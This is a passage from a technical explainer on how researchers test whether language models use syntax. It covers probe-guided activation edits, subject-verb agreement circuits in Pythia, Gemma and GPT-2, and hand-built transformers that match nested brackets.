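The same edits had small and inconsistent effects on a version of BERT trained to answer questions. One test sentence was "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", followed by the question "Who was desperate?" The answer depends on whether the relative clause describes both groups or only the men, but the choice of layer affected the model's answer more than the choice of parse did. Tucker and colleagues took this as a sign that the model might not use the syntax the probe detected, but acknowledged they had not proved it.

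### Duplicate information and missed effects

An edit can fail because the model stores the same information in two places. Suppose an activation records a plural subject twice, as (2, 2), and the later layers read only the first entry. A probe that reads only the second can still be perfectly accurate. Editing the activation until this probe predicts a singular subject gives (2, 1), and the model still chooses the plural verb "rust". A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model does not use the subject's number.

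Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found this kind of duplication in BERT-base. They split each layer 4 vector in half and estimated how much information each half carried about a word's depth in the tree. The first half carried 2.2 nats and the second 2.6 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the halves held entirely separate information, the full vector would carry 4.8 nats, but the estimate was only 2.7.

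They solved this by training the probe with dropout, so that it could not depend on a single copy. In the small example, the probe might learn to average the two numbers. Gradient descent would then lower both equally, giving (1, 1), and the model would switch to "rusts".

Tucker and colleagues repeated the experiment with ambiguous sentences like those in the 2021 study. Without dropout, edits made through depth probes again had little or no effect on masked-word predictions. With 40% dropout, they had a clear effect in the predicted direction. The earlier failure is therefore poor evidence that BERT doesn't use depth. Tucker and colleagues also report causal evidence that some fine-tuned models use syntactic information, and they improved a question-answering model's performance by adding such information to its activations. This also weakens the 2021 study's negative result for question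 answering.

Dropout probes spread the edit over more of the vector, so the edit is more likely to reach the copy of the parse that the model uses. It is also more likely to change other information that accompanies the parse, so a larger effect is not necessarily better evidence that the model uses the tree.

### Unfinished parses in GPT-2

Unlike BERT, GPT-2 has to predict the next word while the sentence is incomplete. After "Even though the band left the party", a reader might take "the party" as the place the band left. If the next words are "went on", "the party" is instead the subject of a new clause.

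Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, represented the unfinished tree as a parser would, with a stack of partial trees. At each step the parser can link the top two trees in either direction or move on to the next word. In the example, it has to decide whether to link "party" to "left". Eisape and colleagues trained three probes to predict these steps:

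- The geometric probe calculates the probability of each step from the distances and depths used in Hewitt and Manning's structural probes.
- The MLP probe gives the vectors for the top two words on the stack to a small neural network.
- The no-stack probe has no explicit stack and uses attention over all the words so far.

Eisape and colleagues then edited GPT-2's activations by gradient descent towards one parse or the other, before the model predicted the next words. In both GPT-2 small and the larger GPT-2 XL, only edits through the MLP probe changed the continuations as expected. The effect was most significant at layer 2 of GPT-2 small, where an edit towards the second reading made continuations like "went on" more likely. The researchers report the average increase as both 3 nats and about eightfold, but these figures disagree, because 3 nats is a factor of about 20 and an eightfold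 increase is 3 bits. They describe the effects as small in absolute terms.

The no-stack probe predicted the parser's steps best of the three, but editing through it did not work, so a good probe score again did not guarantee a successful edit. The geometric probe also failed, so this experiment gives no causal support for structural-probe distances in GPT-2. This failure is not strong evidence against them either, since an edit can miss the copy of the syntactic information that the model uses.

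Eisape and colleagues also tested continuations that should not distinguish between the parses. "That was raging" fits both, so they expected either edit to make it more likely. A full stop fits neither, so they expected its probability to stay the same. The edits did not produce this pattern. Editing through the MLP probe therefore changes something that affects GPT-2's choice between the two continuations, but it may change more than the parse.

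### Moving words to new roles in GPT-OSS

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, edited a more recent model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b. Their method, DISCOVER, approximates the activations as a sum of words bound to roles by tensor products, followed by a linear map:

1. Choose the possible roles. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the role of "polite" is "adjective modifying the object".
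2. Train a vector for every word and every role, along with the linear map, so that the sum comes as close as possible to the model's activations. Each layer gets its own set.
3. Replace the model's activations for the sentence with these sums, and check whether it still gives the right answer.
4. To edit the sentence, subtract one pair of word and role from the model's original activations and add another.

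Moving "polite" to the subject, for example, requires

edited activation = original − ("polite" modifying the object) + ("polite" modifying the subject)

The model should then act as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". McCoy and colleagues assumed that each token's vector also contains information about the words before it, so they edited every vector this change should affect, at every layer.

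GPT-OSS had to make sentences passive, change them from past to present tense or turn them into questions. Other tasks involved arithmetic, logic and code. When the sums replaced the model's activations, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 points of the model's own on every task. McCoy and colleagues then tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. In the tense task, moving an adjective from object to subject worked in 98.0% of cases, moving a prepositional phrase in 89.2% and moving a relative clause in 95.8%. The relative-clause edit is especially relevant to agreement because the model also had to change a verb from singular to plural.

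Roles based only on word order approximated GPT-OSS nearly as well on the language tasks, so the edits might simply have changed a word's position. To test this, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs like these:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from fifth place to eighth. But in the first sentence it moves out of a phrase modifying the subject and into the object, while in the second it moves out of the object and into a phrase modifying the object. If GPT-OSS encodes only position, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other. The table gives the success rates, first for sentences with a modified subject and then for those with a modified object.

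| Task | Modifier | Adjective moves | Matching edit (%) | Edit for the other structure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Prepositional phrase | Later | 100, 94 | 0, 0 |
| Passive | Prepositional phrase | Earlier | 100, 94 | 3, 0 |
| Passive | Relative clause | Later | 100, 99 | 0, 3 |
| Passive | Relative clause | Earlier | 100, 100 | 53, 7 |
| Present tense | Prepositional phrase | Later | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
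| Present tense | Prepositional phrase | Earlier | 100, 100 | 3, 7 |
| Present tense | Relative clause | Later | 98, 100 | 4, 38 |
| Present tense | Relative clause | Earlier | 98, 100 | 39, 61 |

The wrong edit almost never worked with prepositional phrases, so numerical position cannot explain the result. The evidence is more mixed for relative clauses, where the wrong edit worked in up to 61% of cases. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the edits follow sentence structure, since the matching edit was always much more successful.

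The test leaves some simpler explanations open. In the first sentence "popular" comes before the main verb, and in the second it comes after. A model could tell the sentences apart by recording a word's place relative to the verb and the preposition, without grouping the words into nested phrases. Ruling this out would require sentences with the same order of nouns, verbs and prepositions but different structures.

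When McCoy and colleagues edited a word's role by changing only the vectors of the word they were moving, the edit worked much less well. The same restriction usually made little difference when they replaced one word with another. The structure therefore seems to be spread over the vectors of several words, so a patch at a single word could miss much of it.

On every task except arithmetic, DISCOVER could also approximate sentences with combinations of word and role that it had not been trained on. This suggests that GPT-OSS combines words and roles in a regular way, although its own training data probably included these combinations.

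McCoy and colleagues got a different result at the full stop, where a causal model could collect information about the whole sentence. They tested GPT-OSS and six other models, including Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b. For sentences of varied structure, roles based on word order approximated the vector at the full stop better than syntactic roles did, even when the network that read the approximation had to produce a parse tree. The vector at the full stop therefore seems to encode mainly word order.

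The researchers chose the roles in advance, and DISCOVER can succeed with roles that contain more information than the model does. The sentences came from a small artificial grammar, and only GPT-OSS had to use the edited structure in a grammatical task. Its prompt asked for a grammatical change and included a worked example. The edits are good evidence that GPT-OSS uses grammatical roles when it follows such instructions, but it may not rely on the same roles in ordinary next-word prediction. McCoy and colleagues also do not establish how the model computes the roles or which components use them.

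### How edits can mislead

An edit can produce activations that no sentence would produce in the model, and the later layers may then respond in ways that don't reflect how they normally work. Gradient descent carries this risk because it can also produce adversarial images, which make a classifier fail through changes too small for people to notice. Tucker, Qian and Levy point out that their edits aim for valid parses of ambiguous sentences, but a valid parse does not guarantee a normal activation. Researchers can compare the edit with a random change of the same size, or with an edit towards the opposite parse, since general damage should not push predictions in opposite directions. The edited vectors should also resemble those from unambiguous sentences with the same parse, and predictions that do not depend on the parse should hardly change.

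An edit may also remove or change information that is merely correlated with the parse. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its output layer. Restoring basic part of speech raised accuracy above its original level, so the loss of that property could account for the damage. Restoring the type of dependency link raised accuracy to only 74%, compared with 94% originally, so the edit had probably removed other information too. This control is limited because the restored label might compensate for the loss of something else. A more convincing test is to use sentences in which the tree and the correlated feature predict different results, as McCoy and colleagues did with word position.

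Backup copies of the information cause the opposite error, hiding a real effect. To check for them, researchers can train a new probe on the edited activations and on later layers. If it still recovers the original information, the model may be using a remaining copy. Elazar and colleagues removed basic part of speech from each of BERT's first seven layers in turn, with the input words visible. New probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy, so much of the information had survived or been recomputed. In their question-answering experiment, Tucker, Qian and Levy checked that the edited activations gave the intended tree, but they used the same probe that had guided the edit, which could not detect a copy it did not use.

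The subspace-patching illusion is harder to notice. It occurs when a patch works through a dormant pathway, a part of the network that could affect the output but does not vary in normal use. Suppose a model's activation is (1, 0) for a plural subject and (−1, 0) for a singular one. The first number has no effect on the later layers, which determine the verb using information from elsewhere. The second number would affect them, and a negative value would favour "rusts", but in normal use it is always zero.

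A researcher patches the direction (1, 1), which combines the two numbers. The plural activation has a component of (0.5, 0.5) in this direction, and the singular one has (−0.5, −0.5). Swapping the components gives

(1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) + (−0.5, −0.5) = (0, −1)

The second number is now negative, so the model may switch to "rusts". The model never uses this activation to choose the verb, but the patch makes it look as if the researcher has found where the model keeps the subject's number. Replacing the whole vector instead gives (−1, 0), and the verb does not change because the second number is still zero. Patching each number separately has no effect either. In general, a patch to one direction is suspect if it has a much larger effect than replacing the entire vector.

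The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction whose patch best changes the output, because they can find a dormant pathway that happens to give the right answer. The risk is lower for DISCOVER because its training only matches the model's activations and does not reward successful edits. The probes in the parse-editing experiments are also trained without using the model's output. A probe may still give arbitrary weight to a number that never varies, so an edit can activate a dormant pathway by accident. These accidents should differ between training runs, so it helps to repeat an edit with several independently trained probes.

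## How subject number reaches the verb across intervening words

The editing experiments start with a parse and look for its effect on a model's predictions. Research on subject-verb agreement instead starts with something models do well, such as giving "rust" a higher probability than "rusts" after "The keys to the cabinet", and traces it back to the components that produce it. Researchers can now describe in some detail how the plural number of "keys" reaches the verb. They know much less about how a model selects "keys" rather than "cabinet" as the noun the verb should agree with, which is the step that might need a tree.

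### Agreement errors in people and models

In 2016, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg trained recurrent networks to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. The networks could do this when other nouns came between the subject and the verb, but they made more mistakes when the subject was singular and one of those nouns was plural. Two years later, Gulordava and colleagues got similar results from recurrent networks trained only to predict the next word.

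Attractors mislead people too. "The key to the cabinet were rusty" and "The key to the cabinets were rusty" break the same rule, but people read "were" faster in the second sentence, where it follows the plural noun "cabinets". Psycholinguists call this agreement attraction. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) tests for this effect in eleven next-word models, from GPT-2 to Gemma-3, with about 120 million to 4 billion parameters. None had been further trained to follow instructions.

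The experiment measured the verb's surprisal in bits, where each extra bit halves the probability. In sentences like "The slogan on the poster unsurprisingly was designed", correct verbs averaged 5.5 bits and incorrect ones 11.3. When the subject was singular, the wrong verb had 7.2 bits more surprisal than the right one, so a typical model gave "was" about 150 times the probability of "were". Changing "poster" to "posters" reduced this difference by 2.3 bits, which lowered the ratio to about 30. The plural noun weakened the preference for the right verb but did not reverse it in a typical sentence.

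In people, attraction appears reliably only when the subject is singular and the verb is wrong, and the models largely followed this pattern. Correct verbs show no effect partly because they already have nearly all of the two forms' combined probability. If "was" goes from 150 times as likely as "were" to 30 times, its share falls only from 99.3% to 96.8%, which adds about 0.04 bits to its surprisal. With plural subjects, a singular attractor lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by only about 0.4 bits. Larger models gave wrong verbs slightly higher surprisal, but von der Malsburg and Padó found no other effect of model size.

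The results were much less orderly when the verb belonged to a relative clause, as in "The marines that the officer ___". In this example, the subject, "officer", is the noun closest to the verb, and the attractor, "marines", comes earlier. People show the same pattern of attraction in these sentences as in those with prepositional phrases. The models differed greatly from one another, and none reproduced the human pattern. Good performance on "The keys to the cabinet" therefore doesn't reliably predict how a model handles agreement inside an embedded clause.

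### Marking, carrying and selecting number

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) divides agreement in a next-word model into three steps. The model has to mark the subject's number, carry that number to the position where the model predicts the verb ("cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet"), and select the matching verb form.

Earlier studies had found parts of this mechanism. In 2021, Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues intervened on individual neurons in GPT-2 and two other transformers. They found two distinct mechanisms for agreement, depending on the sentence's structure, and sentences with similar structures relied on similar neurons. In 2023, Hao and Linzen showed that BERT encodes the subject's number linearly and that changing this encoding changes the verb form BERT predicts. The encoding was at the subject in the first layer,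 spread over several words in the middle layers, and at the verb in the last layer.

In 2024, Ferrando and Costa-jussà identified how Gemma 2B carries number from the subject to the verb. One attention head writes the subject's number at the last position, where a few neurons in the final layers read it. The model represents number with the same direction in English and Spanish, so an edit based on English sentences can change the number of a Spanish verb.

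In 2025, Marks and colleagues looked for circuits made of features instead of heads. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature has one recognisable meaning, such as "plural noun". The circuits they found for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b had fewer than 250 nodes.

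### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

Yao and colleagues traced how the subject's number reaches the verb in Pythia-1b, an open model with 16 layers and about a billion parameters. Their test set had 192 pairs of sentence beginnings that differed only in the number of the subject, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". The second noun was singular in some pairs and plural in others. The possible verbs were "is", "was", "has" and their plurals.

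They measured the model's preference as an agreement gap, the average logarithm of the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's. The gap was 3.48, so the right verb was about 32 times as likely as the wrong one in a typical sentence. The gap for the other sentence of each pair was −3.48, with the same two verbs kept in the same order in the ratio.

Necessity measures how much of the gap disappears when the researchers replace a component's activations with their average over many sentences. The average contains no information about whether this particular subject is singular or plural. Applied to the whole circuit, the replacement reduced the gap to 0.76:

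necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

Sufficiency measures how far the model moves towards the opposite verb when the component gets its activations from the other sentence of the pair. This swap changed the gap to −2.29:

sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

A sufficiency of 50% would bring the gap to zero. At 83%, the preference reverses, and the verb that was wrong for the original sentence becomes about ten times as likely as the right one. The rest of the model is still running on the original sentence, so "sufficient" does not mean that the circuit could choose verbs on its own.

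The circuit consists of 18 MLP neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12 (counting from 0), and detect plurals. One of these has an average activation of 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on words that are not nouns. The attention head, number 7 in layer 13, carries this information to the last position. The other eight neurons act there in the last two layers. Three of them raise the probability of the right verb, and five lower it. Averaging out those five increases the agreement gap by about a quarter. Yao and colleagues don't explain why the model has neurons that work against agreement.

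Yao and colleagues built the circuit partly by hand. They ranked neurons by a gradient-based estimate of their effect, added some that another method had found, and removed three redundant ones from the resulting 21. They do not present the circuit as the complete mechanism. It leaves out the first MLP layer at the subject because averaging that layer damages the model's predictions in general. They suggest that this layer may create the mark for number, which the ten subject neurons would then strengthen.

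The head's output has 256 dimensions, but a single direction carries almost all the information about the subject's number. Yao and colleagues found this direction by searching for the one that best changed the verb when replaced. A dormant pathway can mislead such a search, but replacing this direction has only slightly more effect than replacing the whole head (71% sufficiency for the direction, 68% for the head), which suggests that the search was not misled here. Replacing the other 255 dimensions has almost no effect.

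### Where the circuit works and where it fails

Yao and colleagues found the circuit with one kind of sentence, then tested it on others.

| Sentence beginning | Necessity (%) | Sufficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors | 78 | 83 |
| The guard that liked the doctor | 86 | 89 |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76 | 80 |
| The guard | 67 | 78 |
| Natural sentences from Wikipedia | 73 | 82 |

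The circuit also works with subjects and verbs that were not in the original sentences, with a sufficiency of 82% for new subjects and 85% for new verbs. Adding adjectives or an opening phrase such as "At the office" makes little difference. Activations from a sentence with a prepositional phrase can even change the verb in a sentence with a relative clause, with a sufficiency of 72% to 78%. The circuit therefore does not depend on a short list of nouns or on the subject's exact place in the sentence.

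In the tests with relative clauses, the noun inside the clause was always singular, so a model could get every item right by choosing a plural verb whenever it had seen any plural noun. The tests with prepositional phrases are better because they include plural attractors. On those sentences, Pythia-1b chose the right verb for both members of a pair 94.8% of the time, and all of its errors involved an attractor whose number differed from the subject's.

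Adding an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", reduces the circuit's sufficiency to 42%. After the swap, the model still prefers the original verb, with a gap of 0.56. The adverb does not impair the model itself, whose gap of 3.70 is slightly larger than without it, so Pythia-1b must be using components outside the circuit to choose the verb in these sentences. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons in the last layers only work when the verb directly follows a noun phrase. If so, this circuit is one of several mechanisms for agreement.

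### The mechanism changes after the model has learned agreement

Yao and colleagues used copies of the Pythia models saved during training to see when the circuit formed. Through training step 512, the models always preferred singular verbs. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, Pythia-1b chose correctly in 99.0% of the pairs. The components responsible for this behaviour changed afterwards, though the behaviour itself changed little.

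The table shows how many neurons at the subject are needed to reach 50% necessity and sufficiency without the head, followed by each main head's score, which is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency.

| Training step | Subject neurons needed | Layer 15, head 7 (%) | Layer 15, head 2 (%) | Layer 13, head 7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49 | 31 | below 4 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43 | 18 | 22 |
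| 18,000 | 21 | 25 | 15 | 41 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9 | 14 | 55 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4 | 14 | 67 |

The model first used hundreds of neurons for agreement and later only a few dozen. Most neurons in the smaller sets had also been in the earlier, larger ones. As the layer 13 head took over from the layer 15 head, the neurons that had worked with the old head began to work with the new one.

Yao and colleagues also followed ten training runs of Pythia-410m, a smaller model. The number of neurons needed usually fell in these runs too, although it also rose sharply in two that had sudden training failures. The leading head changed in six of the ten runs, and no run kept the same top three. The agreement task does not seem to require a particular head, so we can learn little about which components one model uses by studying the circuit in another, even if the two have the same design and nearly the same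 accuracy.

### Other agreement circuits

Models may use different components to carry subject number to the verb but represent it in much the same form. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for this shared form in Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B, Qwen2.5 32B and three sizes of GPT-2. His method selects directions along which the activations vary and to which the choice of verb is sensitive. Requiring both helps avoid selecting dormant pathways, which do not vary in normal use.

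In all six models, a single direction at the last word controlled agreement in the later layers. Schiffman measured how often a plural prompt produced a stronger preference for plural verbs than a singular prompt did, with chance at 0.5. Keeping only this direction gave a score of at least 0.91. Removing it gave 0.25 or less, which is below chance, so the remaining directions favoured the wrong verb and must also contain information about number.

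Reversing the direction after "The key next to the cabinets" reduced the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman applied the edit throughout a longer text, GPT-2 Medium produced "all men is created equal" and "they is endowed". The edit also affected "has" and "have", which he had not used to find the direction. The six models therefore use a general representation of number at the last word. But by that point each model has already combined any information from the two nouns, so this representation cannot show how the model determined which noun the verb should agree with.

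Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, searched GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads and found 12 that chose the right verb after singular names such as "Alice" with 65% accuracy, against 70% for the full model. But a circuit that always preferred singular verbs would also pass that test. On plural subjects such as "Alice and Bob", an expanded circuit of 23 heads was right only 53% of the time, while the full model was right 88% of the time. The circuit for a combined test, which also varied tense, negation and other features, had 125 of the 144 heads. Africa warns against drawing conclusions from the circuits that performed badly, because the search added heads one at a time and could miss those that only work together. The sentences had no attractors, so they don't test whether the heads can identify a subject among several nouns.

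### Plural as a mark, singular as the default

A model could represent number with two marks, one for singular and one for plural, or with only a plural mark, whose absence means singular. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found mainly the second. They used sparse autoencoders to look for features that separate singular from plural nouns and affect the verb. Almost all the features they found were active on plural nouns and weak or absent on singular ones.

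To test a feature, the researchers swapped its value between a singular and a plural sentence and measured how much of the normal difference in verb preference the swap reproduced. They used 367 pairs of verb forms, so a few common verbs like "is" and "are" could not dominate the result. The table lists the strongest feature for each model in sentences like "The man that the dog sees".

| Model | Removing the feature from plural nouns (%) | Adding it to singular nouns (%) |
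|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 64 | 21 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 56 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 46 | 69 |

Making a plural noun act as singular was easier than the reverse in Pythia-70m and Gemma, but harder in Llama. Llama also had one feature for singular number that affected the verb. In Pythia-70m, singular verbs seem to be the default, and a plural subject makes the verb plural mainly by suppressing a feature that would otherwise select a singular verb.

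The method may exaggerate the asymmetry. A sparse autoencoder can use only a limited number of features for each vector, so it may leave the more common number unmarked even if the model treats the two alike. The neurons in Pythia-1b are evidence against this explanation, because Yao and colleagues found them without a sparse autoencoder. All ten neurons at the subject respond to plurals, and they respond to singular nouns about as strongly as to words that are not nouns. The default seems to apply mainly at the noun, since some of the neurons that determine the verb's form in Pythia-1b promote singular forms and others promote plural ones.

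Marking only plurals does not by itself make plural attractors more harmful than singular ones. Suppose an attention head gives the subject 95% of its attention and the attractor 5%, with plural marked as 1 and singular as 0. The head outputs 0 for "The key to the cabinet" and 0.05 for "The key to the cabinets". It outputs 1 for "The keys to the cabinets" and 0.95 for "The keys to the cabinet". Changing the attractor's number shifts the output by 0.05 in both cases. Plural attractors do more harm only if a later part of the model is more sensitive to a rise from 0 to 0.05 than to a drop from 1 to 0.95.

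Solinsky and Pakhomov traced some attraction errors in Pythia-70m to the route that number information takes. When other words separate the subject from its verb, this information reaches the last word before the verb by two routes. One goes directly from the subject, and the other passes through the word right after the subject, such as "that". Through the second route, a plural main subject leaves a "choose a plural verb" feature on every word of a following relative clause.

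The feature helps with the main verb, which comes after the clause, but interferes with agreement inside the clause. After "The boys that the mother", the next verb should be singular, yet the plural of "boys" is already present at "mother". When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the feature there, the model's preference for singular verbs increased and much of the attraction disappeared. A similar effect may explain why the models tested by von der Malsburg and Padó differed on verbs in relative clauses, but that study did not include Pythia-70m.

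A parser would keep the grammatical number of "boys" separate from that of "mother" until the relative clause was complete. Pythia-70m does not fully separate them, but its subject feature is still strong enough to make the right verb form more likely in many sentences.

### How a head might find the subject

An attention head's queries and keys determine which words it attends to, and its values determine what it copies from them. In Pythia-1b, the direction that carries grammatical number belongs to the values. If the model has a syntactic tree, the tree should affect the queries and keys, since they determine whether the head attends to "keys" or "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet".

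Yao and colleagues measured which positions supply the number that the layer 13 head carries. About twice as much comes from the subject as from the preposition after it, and very little comes from other positions. A preposition has no number of its own, so an earlier component must have copied the subject's number there, much as on the indirect route in Pythia-70m. The two sentences in each pair differ only in the subject, so this measurement cannot show whether the head also reads the attractor's number. Yao and colleagues did not analyse the queries and keys that direct the head to these positions.

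Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for a "subject" feature in the queries and keys. They chose a head in the last layer of Pythia-70m that carried 56% of the effect of the main plural-noun feature on a plural-verb feature. They then removed 1,024 features from the head's query, one at a time. About 11.0% of these removals weakened the connection by more than half, but so did 11.6% of removals in random directions. They concluded that their autoencoder was unsuitable for queries and keys and abandoned the search, so the result is not evidence that the head lacks a subject feature.

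An attention head could find the right noun without a parse by following any of several simple rules. The rule "read the first noun" works for most of Yao and colleagues' sentences but fails on "At the office, the guard near the doctors", where Pythia-1b makes the verb agree with "guard". The rule "read the first noun outside a prepositional phrase" works for every type of sentence they tested, including the 80 natural ones, which all begin with "The" and the subject. This second rule requires little more than parts of speech, so the circuit's success on these sentences is not evidence that the model uses a tree to find the subject.

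Other sentences can distinguish this rule from its alternatives. A verb follows each sentence beginning in the table, and the last two columns show which noun each rule would select.

| Sentence beginning | Subject of the next verb | First noun outside a prepositional phrase | Latest noun outside a prepositional phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | keys | keys | keys |
| Near the cabinets the key | key | key | key |
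| The key that the guards carry | key | key | guards |
| The key that the guards near the door | guards | key | guards |

Neither rule works for all four. A model could combine them by using the latest noun until a verb has appeared after "that", and the first noun afterwards. It would need to record whether the relative clause has ended, which is much less information than a full parse. Ravfogel and colleagues' edits suggest that BERT uses such a record.

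A direct test would have to change which noun the head selects rather than the number it copies. Researchers could swap the attention keys at "key" and "guards" but not the values, then check whether the head's attention moves and the verb changes with it. They would also need sentences in which the tree and the simpler rules select different nouns, one singular and one plural. If the same edit worked in prepositional phrases, relative clauses and sentences with an adverb, it would be evidence of a general representation of the subject. If each construction needed its own edit, a set of learned patterns would fit the results better.

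The combined rule also fails when clauses are nested more deeply. In "The key that the guards who the chief trusts ___", the next verb should be "carry", because its subject is "guards", which is neither the first noun nor the most recent. The verb "trusts" has already completed the inner clause, so the next verb belongs to the clause around it. To get such sentences right at any depth, a model has to match each verb to the most recent clause that still lacks one, as a closing bracket matches the most recent open bracket.

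## How a transformer can match nested brackets

We can write "The key that the guards who the chief trusts carry is rusty" as a string of brackets. If a singular subject and its verb become `[` and `]`, and a plural subject and its verb become `{` and `}`, the sentence becomes `[{[]}]`. Choosing "carry" after "trusts" is then the same problem as choosing `}` after `[{[]`. Researchers study this problem with strings that contain only brackets.

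### Why researchers use brackets

Nesting is the core of phrase structure, and a bracket string contains little else. Brackets have no meanings that could help a probe, and the correct analysis is undisputed at every step. The drawback is that brackets mark the structure explicitly, while in English a model has to work out where phrases begin and end.

Dyck-(k,m) is the language of balanced bracket strings with k bracket types and nesting depth at most m. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. A conventional program checks such a string with a stack, a list that it can change only at one end. It adds each opening bracket to the end of the list. The last item, called the stack top, is the most recent bracket still open. At a closing bracket, the program removes the stack top and checks that the two brackets have the same type. The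 table traces the string `([{}])`, which belongs to Dyck-(3,3).

| Symbol read | Stack afterwards | Depth | Stack top | What can come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | 1 | `(` | any opening bracket, or `)` |
| `[` | `([` | 2 | `[` | any opening bracket, or `]` |
| `{` | `([{` | 3 | `{` | only `}` |
| `}` | `([` | 2 | `[` | any opening bracket, or `]` |
| `]` | `(` | 1 | `(` | any opening bracket, or `)` |
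| `)` | empty | 0 | none | any opening bracket, or the end |

With one type of bracket, a counter is enough. The string is balanced if the depth (opening brackets minus closing brackets so far) never falls below zero and ends at zero. With two types, counting each type separately fails because it accepts `([)]`. A test of whether a model tracks nesting therefore needs at least two types.

In 1959, Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger showed that any language with a context-free grammar can be built from brackets. The rules of such a grammar expand a category in the same way whatever surrounds it, as in "a noun phrase can be an article followed by a noun". The construction starts with all the balanced strings over enough bracket types, keeps those that pass a test needing only a fixed amount of memory, and replaces each bracket with some words or with nothing. Only the nesting needs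 unlimited memory. The theorem does not imply that a model that matches brackets can parse English, because a parser has to reverse the replacement and recover brackets that the words do not show.

*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) argues that limiting how deeply brackets can nest makes them more like human language. It cites evidence that clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep.

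### Counting, then looking back

A standard transformer has no stack, although some designs add one as a separate module. Yao, Peng and colleagues proved that two ordinary layers are nevertheless enough to generate Dyck-(k,m). They chose the weights by hand, so the proof shows that such a network exists, not that training would find it. It works as follows:

1. The vector for each symbol contains its bracket type, a 1 for an opening bracket or a 0 for a closing one, and its position i divided by the length n.
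2. In the first layer, an attention head gives equal weight to every symbol so far. It counts each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, so its output is the depth d divided by i.
3. The rest of the first layer turns this average into a direction that depends only on the depth.
4. In the second layer, another head finds the latest opening bracket at the current depth, which is the stack top.
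5. The last MLP allows the closing bracket of that type, and also any opening bracket if the depth is below m. When the depth is zero, the head selects the start marker instead, and the string can end.

The third step is necessary because the same depth gives different averages at different positions. After `([` the average is 2/2 = 1, and after `([{}` it is 2/4 = 0.5, although the depth is 2 both times. The network represents depth d as the direction

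(cos θ, sin θ), where tan θ = d / (m + 2 − d)

Dividing both m + 2 − d and d by the position i leaves their ratio unchanged, so layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales each vector, can remove the effect of position. With m = 3, depth 2 gives the vector (3, 2), which becomes about (0.83, 0.55) when scaled to length one. The dot product of two such scaled vectors is 1 if the depths are equal and less than 1 otherwise.

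The second layer's head gives each earlier symbol j the score

20m² × (dot product of the two depth directions) + j/n + 2 × (1 if j is an opening bracket, 0 if not)

Here are the scores after `([{}`, ignoring the start and end markers, so that n = 6:

| Symbol | Depth after it | Depth match | Position | Opening bracket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | 169.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 171.7 |
| `[` | 2 | 180.0 | 0.3 | 2 | 182.3 |
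| `{` | 3 | 166.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 168.7 |
| `}` | 2 | 180.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 180.7 |

The head selects `[`, so the network allows `]`. If several opening brackets have the right depth, the position term favours the latest, which must still be open. If it had closed, the depth would have fallen below its current value, and only a later opening bracket at the same depth could have raised it again.

The construction needs the head to choose only the highest score, but ordinary attention would still give `}` about 16% of the weight here. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of algorithms written directly into transformer weights, shows how to fix this by multiplying all the scores by a factor large enough to bring ordinary attention as close to a single choice as the task requires.

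A recurrent network has to carry the whole stack forward in one state, so its memory must grow with the maximum depth m. A transformer needs much less memory per symbol because it doesn't copy the stack. Each opening bracket stays at its own position, and later positions can attend to it there. However, Yang and colleagues cite a proof that no single-layer transformer of fixed size can recognise Dyck languages at every length.

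### Matching neighbours in rounds

*The Transformer Cookbook* also describes a network that never computes depth. This network is adapted from another construction by Yao, Peng and colleagues, and it checks whether a complete string is balanced instead of predicting the next symbol.

Every bracket starts with a mark that means "not yet matched". In each round, it attends to the nearest unmatched symbol on each side. If the nearest unmatched symbol to the right of an opening bracket is a closing bracket of the same type, both brackets change their marks to "matched", and later rounds skip them. For `([{}])`, the first round matches `{}`, the second matches `[]` and the third matches `()`. A final layer accepts the string if no bracket is still unmatched.

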